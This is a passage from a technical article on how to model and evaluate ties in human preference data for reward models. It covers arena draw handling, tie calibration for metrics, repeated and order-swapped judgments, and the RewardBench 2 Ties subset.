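Most of these methods need data that separate incomparable responses from equal ones. Wang doubts that an explicit "incommensurable" answer could supply such data at scale. The concept is unfamiliar, and respondents would have to distinguish it reliably from indifference and uncertainty, which takes careful conceptual work. A small group of trained experts might manage it, but they would not represent the public.

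Behavioral research offers some indirect evidence that a single "can't choose" button would mix conflicting options with similarly attractive ones. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* cites a 1992 study by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, in which people postponed a decision more often when the options conflicted more, and a 1997 study by Ravi Dhar, in which people postponed more often when the options were similarly attractive. People evidently respond to both situations in the same way.

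In a 2022 study, Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that people who could postpone a choice chose more consistently than people who had to choose. A model with incomplete preferences explained their behavior better than standard rational choice did. This supports letting annotators decline to choose, and it suggests that at least some of those who decline have real gaps in their preferences. But postponing a decision isn't the same as calling two options incomparable, and none of these findings shows that annotators can sort their own ties into "equal" and "incomparable".

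Plain wording may make it easier for annotators to explain a tie. They can choose "each is better in a different way" without knowing the philosophical concept behind it. However, that answer only describes how the responses differ, and two responses with different strengths can still be equally good overall.

A developer can check ties with this reason without relying on how annotators describe them. The developer could edit one response to make it definitely better and confirm that annotators prefer the edited version to the original. Some days later, the same annotators would compare the edited version with the other response, mixed in with unrelated pairs. Asking immediately would suggest that the edit ought to change their answer. If the edited response wins about as often as it did against its original, the two original responses were probably close to equal, and the 0.5 label was reasonable.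 If most of the ties remain, the annotators are weighing a conflict or can't judge an important part of the responses. To help find out which, the developer could check the facts for them and ask again, because new information should resolve ties caused by uncertainty more often than ties caused by a conflict.

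## Checking whether a treatment of ties works

Developers usually test a reward model only on pairs with a winner, so the result doesn't show how well the model handles ties. A better test uses held-out human judgments that include ties. The likelihood the model gives these judgments shows whether something is wrong, and four other checks help find the cause.

| Check | What the developer compares | Sign of failure |
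|---|---|---|
| Held-out likelihood | The model's three probabilities with a constant forecast | The constant forecast does as well |
| Tie rate by reward difference | Observed and predicted ties at each distance | A flat line, or many ties at large distances |
| Tie rate by annotator and prompt type | Observed and predicted ties in each group | Errors that cancel out in the total |
| Repeated judgments | The share of ties that repeat with the overall tie rate | Ties repeat no more often than the overall rate |
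| Swapped order | Wins for the left and right response | The winner changes with the side |

### Likelihood on held-out judgments

A tie model gives every pair a probability for a win for A, a tie and a win for B. The loss for each judgment is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's answer, and the developer averages it over the held-out pairs. A baseline is a constant forecast that gives every pair the overall rates. If 30% of judgments are ties and A and B each win 35%, the constant forecast's average loss is 1.10.

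Suppose that on a certain kind of pair annotators choose A 60% of the time, call a tie 25% of the time and choose B 15% of the time. A model that predicts exactly these rates has an average loss of 0.94 on such pairs. A model that predicts 88% for A, 2% for a tie and 10% for B also favors A, so it has the same accuracy on pairs with a winner, but its loss is 1.40. The constant forecast, which predicts the same rates for every pair, has a lower loss of 1.09.

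Dropping ties or labeling them 0.5 produces a reward model without a tie outcome, so the developer has to add one before comparing models. The developer keeps the trained scores fixed and uses a separate set of judgments to choose a tie parameter and a factor that multiplies every reward difference. The developer should adjust every model in the comparison this way. Otherwise, one could lose just because its rewards are on a different scale.

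A lower loss can come entirely from better predictions of which pairs tie. To see whether the ranking improved too, the developer can compute the loss on the untied judgments alone, using P(A wins) / (P(A wins) + P(B wins)) as the probability that A wins given no tie.

The final figures should come from pairs that the developer didn't use to choose any settings. Afsharrad and colleagues report that their ordered-threshold method predicted the exact grade for about 55% of validation pairs but only 29.7% of test pairs.

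### Tie rate against predicted reward difference

The developer sorts the held-out pairs by the absolute value of the predicted reward difference d, splits them into about ten groups, and compares the observed and predicted tie rates in each group. The table shows the tie rates predicted by a Rao–Kupper model with θ = 3 and two patterns that would be evidence against the model.

| Size of d | Predicted ties | One judgment in five is a tie for other reasons | Ties unrelated to d |
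|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 35% |
| 1 | 42% | 53% | 35% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 29% | 35% |
| 5 | 2% | 21% | 35% |

In the third column, the tie rate falls with distance but levels off at about 20%. Annotators who call a tie whenever they can't judge a pair would produce this pattern. A developer should read some of the tied pairs with large predicted differences to find what the annotators missed or what the reward model got wrong.

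A flat line may mean that the ties have little to do with the quality of the responses, or that the reward model's scores are too inaccurate to show the connection. The untied votes help distinguish the two. If the higher-scoring response wins more often as d grows, the scores are informative and something other than response quality causes the ties. If its win rate is also flat, the reward model has learned little.

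### Draws between anonymous chatbots

The largest published check of this kind concerns chatbots. On the website Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), users compare responses from two anonymous models. Rating systems turn the results into a score for each model, treating a draw as evidence that the two models are equally strong. Tang and colleagues questioned this assumption.

In the Elo system, known from chess, a model's rating after a battle is

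new rating = old rating + K · (y − E), with E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)).

Here y is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the step size. A model rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected score E of 0.76, so a draw lowers its rating by 0.26K and raises the opponent's by the same amount. This update has the same form as a training step on a 0.5 label.

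The study used three public datasets.

| Dataset | Battles | Systems compared |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 106,000 | 55 text-only language models |
| SearchArena | 24,000 | 13 models that search for information |
| VisionArena | 30,000 | 17 models that also process images |

Tang and colleagues went through the battles in order and predicted each result from the current ratings before updating them. They predicted a draw when the two models' chances of winning differed by no more than a margin, which they chose on the first 5% of each dataset. Then they repeated the test without updating the ratings after draws, but still included draws in the test. They kept the margin chosen for the standard method so that the tuning would not favor the new one.

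They tested Elo, Glicko-2, TrueSkill and the version of Bradley–Terry that Chatbot Arena used. Glicko-2 and TrueSkill also track how uncertain each rating is. The table shows the percentage of battles that each system predicted correctly in two of the three datasets. The last column gives the researchers' average relative gain across all three.

| Rating system | SearchArena, with draw updates | Without | VisionArena, with draw updates | Without | Average relative gain |
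|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.94 | 45.03 | 42.80 | 45.07 | 3.0% |
| Bradley–Terry | 46.28 | 47.29 | 46.96 | 47.46 | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 46.95 | 47.91 | 46.88 | 47.03 | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 46.86 | 46.90 | 47.17 | 47.45 | 0.5% |

Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, though the gains were small, between 0.04 and 2.27 percentage points in these two datasets. Skipping the same number of updates at random changed almost nothing, so the benefit came from skipping draws in particular. The ratings also predicted draws better at every margin tested.

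To find out what does predict a draw, they had the language model GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of the queries in 3,000 LMArena battles from 0 to 5. The risk ratio, which is the chance of a draw in one group divided by the chance in a comparison group, was 1.37 for the easiest queries and 1.35 for the most objective ones. If the usual draw rate is 35%, a ratio of 1.37 corresponds to a rate of about 48%. Users were less likely to call a draw on the most subjective queries, and the ratings in between made no significant difference.

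The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. Across all 106,000 battles, the risk ratio stayed close to 1 except in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps, where it was 0.89 to 0.96.

### What the arena study implies for reward models

Many of these chatbots were close in strength, so the rating gaps may have been too small for the flat relation between gaps and draws to count against either tie model. On LMArena, three of the four rating systems picked the winner in only about 61% of battles that had one. If one model wins 61% of the untied votes against another and equal models draw 35% of the time, the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models both predict about 34% draws. Even if it wins 75%, they predict 30% and 32%, which are 0.86 and 0.91 times the rate for equal models.

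The accuracy gains are better evidence, and suggest that pulling two ratings together after every draw makes the ratings less accurate. This would happen if draws depended mostly on the query, because a draw on "What is the capital of France?" contains almost no information about which model is stronger. A Davidson model with a separate tie parameter for each query would also ignore such draws.

However, Arena rates models across many queries, whereas a reward model scores two responses to one prompt. Two chatbots of very different strength can both answer an easy question correctly. A reward model should then score the two responses equally, even though the draw wrongly suggests that the chatbots are equally strong. Tang and colleagues' own explanation is that both models succeed on easy queries, which implies that many tied responses are about equally good.

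GPT-4.1's difficulty ratings may differ from a user's, and rating a query's difficulty doesn't measure how well the two models answered it. Still, the results suggest letting the tie parameter vary with the prompt. A developer can test this change by comparing the held-out likelihood with and without it.

### How arenas count "tie" and "both are bad"

Arena users who don't pick a winner can vote "tie" or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed about 1.8 million anonymous battles from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that users chose "tie" in 18.7% of them and "both are bad" in 17.0%. Together these make up 35.7%, in the middle of the 30–40% range that Tang and colleagues report for draws, so the draws in that range probably include both votes. If so, and if ties are more common on easy queries and "both are bad" votes on hard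 ones, the combined rate could partly hide how each vote depends on difficulty.

The ratings depend on how we count ties and "both are bad" votes. Suppose 30 of 100 users prefer model A, 20 prefer model B, 25 call it a tie and 25 say both are bad.

| Treatment | Wins for A | Wins for B | Estimate of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count both kinds as half a win each | 55 | 45 | 0.20 |
| Split ties, drop "both are bad" | 42.5 | 32.5 | 0.27 |
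| Drop both kinds | 30 | 20 | 0.41 |
| Split ties, count "both are bad" as a loss for A | 42.5 | 57.5 | −0.30 |

Chen, Zheng and Zhu count both kinds as half a win when they calculate model ratings. The last row shows a mistake that is easy to make when reusing public data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database of Arena votes, records a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and a loss or "both bad" as 0. These values can be useful for studying how often a model satisfies people. But as a training target for "A is better", they count every "both bad" vote as a win for B, which reverses the ranking in the example.

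In 2023, Arena's Bradley–Terry ratings counted a draw as both a win and a loss, according to Tang and colleagues. Its current rule is less clear. Arena's *FAQ* describes Bradley–Terry ratings based on votes that users cast before they learn the models' names. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* introduces the open-source software behind the leaderboards, which offers Bradley–Terry and an extension that can adjust for features such as style. Neither document mentions a model with a tie outcome or a rule for "both are bad" votes. Anyone who compares reward differences with Arena ratings should first check how the code and data preparation handle these votes.

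### Tie rates by annotator and type of prompt

A model can predict the right number of ties overall and still be wrong about every group. Suppose half the comparisons are about code and half are casual conversation. If the model predicts 30% ties for both, but annotators mark 45% of the code comparisons and 15% of the conversation comparisons as ties, the overall rate is 30% for both the model and the annotators.

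For each annotator, the developer can add up the predicted tie probabilities of the pairs that person judged and compare the sum with the number of ties they reported. This adjusts for some people receiving closer pairs than others. If an annotator judged 200 pairs with a predicted tie probability of 30% each, the expected number of ties is 60, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. A count of 96 would be more than five standard deviations above that. Among 40 annotators, about two will fall outside the usual 95% range by chance, so a single small deviation means little.

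The same check is essential when language models supply the labels, because their tie rate can change so much with the prompt that it is a poor guide to which arguments are equally good. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) compares human and automatic judgments of arguments. People called ties in 14–18% of 13,952 comparisons, depending on whether they were judging logic, rhetoric or dialectic. The small model Mistral-7B labeled up to 92% of comparisons as ties when its prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Models prone to ties called fewer when the prompt instead included a few worked examples, but they tended to favor one argument more strongly.

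### Repeated judgments

Developers can ask annotators to judge some pairs again to see whether ties depend on the pair or vary from one judgment to the next. They then compare how often tied pairs are tied again with the overall tie rate.

The Rao–Kupper model also predicts how often ties repeat. If equal numbers of pairs have a d of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and θ is 3, the overall tie rate is 32%. The model predicts that 39% of the tied pairs will tie again when they are judged a second time, because it assumes that each judgment has new random noise. If only 32% tie again, a tie on the first judgment doesn't help predict the second. Distinguishing these two rates requires judging about 360 tied pairs again.

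A repeat rate of 70% would also contradict the model, since annotators' ties would then be much more stable than random noise would make them. Perhaps some prompts reliably produce ties, or some annotators habitually choose them. Annotators may also remember their earlier answers. Checking tie rates by prompt type and annotator can help decide between these explanations.

Standards can change if the rounds are far apart. Chen, Zheng and Zhu examined almost 1.3 million of the Arena votes, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties hardly changed. In 14 pairs that users judged often in both years, the "both are bad" share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts barely reduced the trend.

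The change also appeared when the same voter judged the same two models more than a month apart, with an increase of 2.30 points a month. These aren't true repeats, because the voters wrote new prompts and the platform identified voters only by network address. People became harder to satisfy but still ranked the models the same way, since the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

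A developer who merges "tie" and "both are bad" could see the tie parameter rise over time even if the responses and the rate of real ties haven't changed. One remedy is to include the same response pairs in every round of annotation and measure the change on those. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the monthly change from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average trend for 18 models fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

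### Swapped order of responses

To check for position bias, the developer shows some pairs in both orders, either to different annotators or to the same annotator after a delay. A higher overall win rate for the left response is evidence of bias only if the developer assigned the sides at random.

The tie rate alone is not enough to detect position bias. Suppose two responses are equally good, the tie parameter θ is 3, and being on the left adds 0.3 to the perceived reward difference. The left response then wins 31% of the time and the right one 20%, but ties fall only from 50% to 49%. The bias is easier to see in the untied votes, where the left response gets 61%. About 170 untied votes would be enough to detect it.

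Swapping the order of the responses can also test the reward model when the data contain only forced choices. Pairs whose winner changes with the order are probably close, so their reward differences should be smaller than those of pairs whose winner stays the same. If the differences are just as large, the model has learned to separate responses that annotators couldn't.

Language models used as judges also need this check. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, larger models called fewer ties than smaller ones but chose argument A more often than B. If a judge picks the left response in both orders, a developer may count the pair as a tie but should label it separately from pairs the judge called a tie.

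### Choosing a tie margin

Two real-valued scores are almost never exactly equal, so a reward model that outputs only scores will practically never predict a tie. Developers usually solve this by setting a tie margin ε and counting a pair as a predicted tie if its scores differ by no more than ε.

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, developed this method for automatic metrics that score machine translations. Professional translators had marked the errors in each translation, and 53% of the English–German pairs had equal human scores, mostly because both translations were free of errors. Two leading metrics gave equal scores to about 1% of the pairs. The researchers measure accuracy as

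(correctly ranked pairs + correctly predicted ties) / all pairs.

Tie calibration sets the margin ε by trying the observed score differences and keeping the one that gives the highest accuracy. Where the best margin was above zero, it ranged from 0.01 for one metric to 15 for another, because the metrics use different scales. A margin chosen for one reward model therefore has no meaning for another.

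A developer who reports accuracy with ties should compare it with the accuracy of calling every pair a tie. On the English–German data, that baseline is 53.4%, and the best metric reached only 60.5%. Because a model can score well on accuracy by calling nearly every pair a tie, the developer should also report how many of the human ties the model found and how many of its predicted ties were correct, along with the same two figures for clear pairs.

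Deutsch and colleagues choose the margin on the test data, arguing that this is fair as long as every metric gets the same treatment. With tens of thousands of pairs, one extra parameter can't inflate the result much. With a few hundred pairs, it is safer to choose the margin on separate data that have a similar tie rate. For one metric, the best English–German margin from 2021 worked about as well in 2022, but the Chinese–English margin did not, probably because the share of ties had risen from 23% to 41%.

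The ties predicted by a margin also don't sort responses into groups of equal quality. If three responses score 1, 2 and 3 and the margin ε is 1, the second ties with both others, but the first and third don't tie with each other.

Leaving ties out of an evaluation can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one. The translation researchers' usual correlation is undefined when a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so they left those sentences out of the average. The metric MaTESe then beat Metric-X by 0.281 to 0.270, but its average covered only 773 sentences, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X led by 0.296 to 0.281.

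### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

The benchmark RewardBench 2 tests ties without a margin. Its Ties subset contains 102 prompts that Malik and colleagues wrote with some help from AI models, each with several correct answers and several wrong ones. The score combines two requirements:

- Every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.
- The gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

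Suppose a reward model gives three colors of the rainbow scores of 4.0, 3.6 and 3.1, and its highest score for a wrong answer is 2.5. The model meets the first requirement but not the second, because the gap between the lowest correct score and the highest wrong one is 0.6, which is smaller than the spread of 0.9 among the correct answers. If it scored the colors 3.6, 3.5 and 3.4 instead, it would meet both. Multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change either result, so reward models with different scales can be compared.

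The best model overall is not the best on ties.

| Model | Average of all six subsets | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 67.4 |

A model can do well on this subset without any special treatment of ties. Malik and colleagues trained plain Bradley–Terry models from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best one scored 62.4 on Ties when trained on one preference dataset, 56.0 when trained on another and 87.6 when trained on both. A developer who adds tied pairs to the training data should therefore compare the resulting model with one trained on the same number of additional ordinary pairs instead.

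The subset covers only ties between equally correct answers. It doesn't test ties between two bad responses or between two responses with different strengths. Researchers, not annotators, decided what counts as a tie. Some evaluations exclude the subset, including *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), because it doesn't fit the study's evaluation setting.

A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better language model. Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one language model with a reward model that scored 72.9 on the whole benchmark, and the language model averaged 54.5 on other tests. Another language model, trained with a reward model that scored 55.6, averaged 60.7. The higher-scoring reward model was built on a different fine-tuned version of Llama 8B from the language model it was training, and the researchers found that this mismatch can hurt performance. To compare two treatments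 of ties, a developer should use the same starting model for both and also test the resulting language models.

### When counting ties reverses the ranking

Suppose annotators find four responses to a prompt equally good, a fifth better, and a sixth better still. This example adapts one from Deutsch and colleagues to two reward models with real-valued scores.

| Response | Human judgment | Model X | Model Y |
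|---|---|---|---|
| A | Acceptable | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | Acceptable | 0.0 | 1 |
| C | Acceptable | 0.2 | 2 |
| D | Acceptable | 0.1 | 3 |
| E | Good | 2.0 | 4 |
| F | Excellent | 1.4 | 5 |

The six responses form 15 pairs, of which nine have a winner and six are ties. Of the nine pairs with a winner, Model X gets eight right, wrongly ranking E above F, and Model Y gets all nine right. With a margin of 0.5, chosen using separate data, Model X predicts all six ties and Model Y predicts none.

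| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without ties | 8 of 9 (89%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Accuracy with ties | 14 of 15 (93%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |

Even the best margin for these six responses would raise Model Y's low score only to 10 of 15, because the model puts D as far above A as it puts F above C.

Which model is better depends on its use. If a developer generates all six responses and shows users the one with the highest score, Model Y is better, because it picks F and Model X picks E. But if a language model in training rarely writes anything as good as E or F, Model Y would mainly train it to write D instead of A, with no gain in quality, while Model X would leave that choice almost unchanged.
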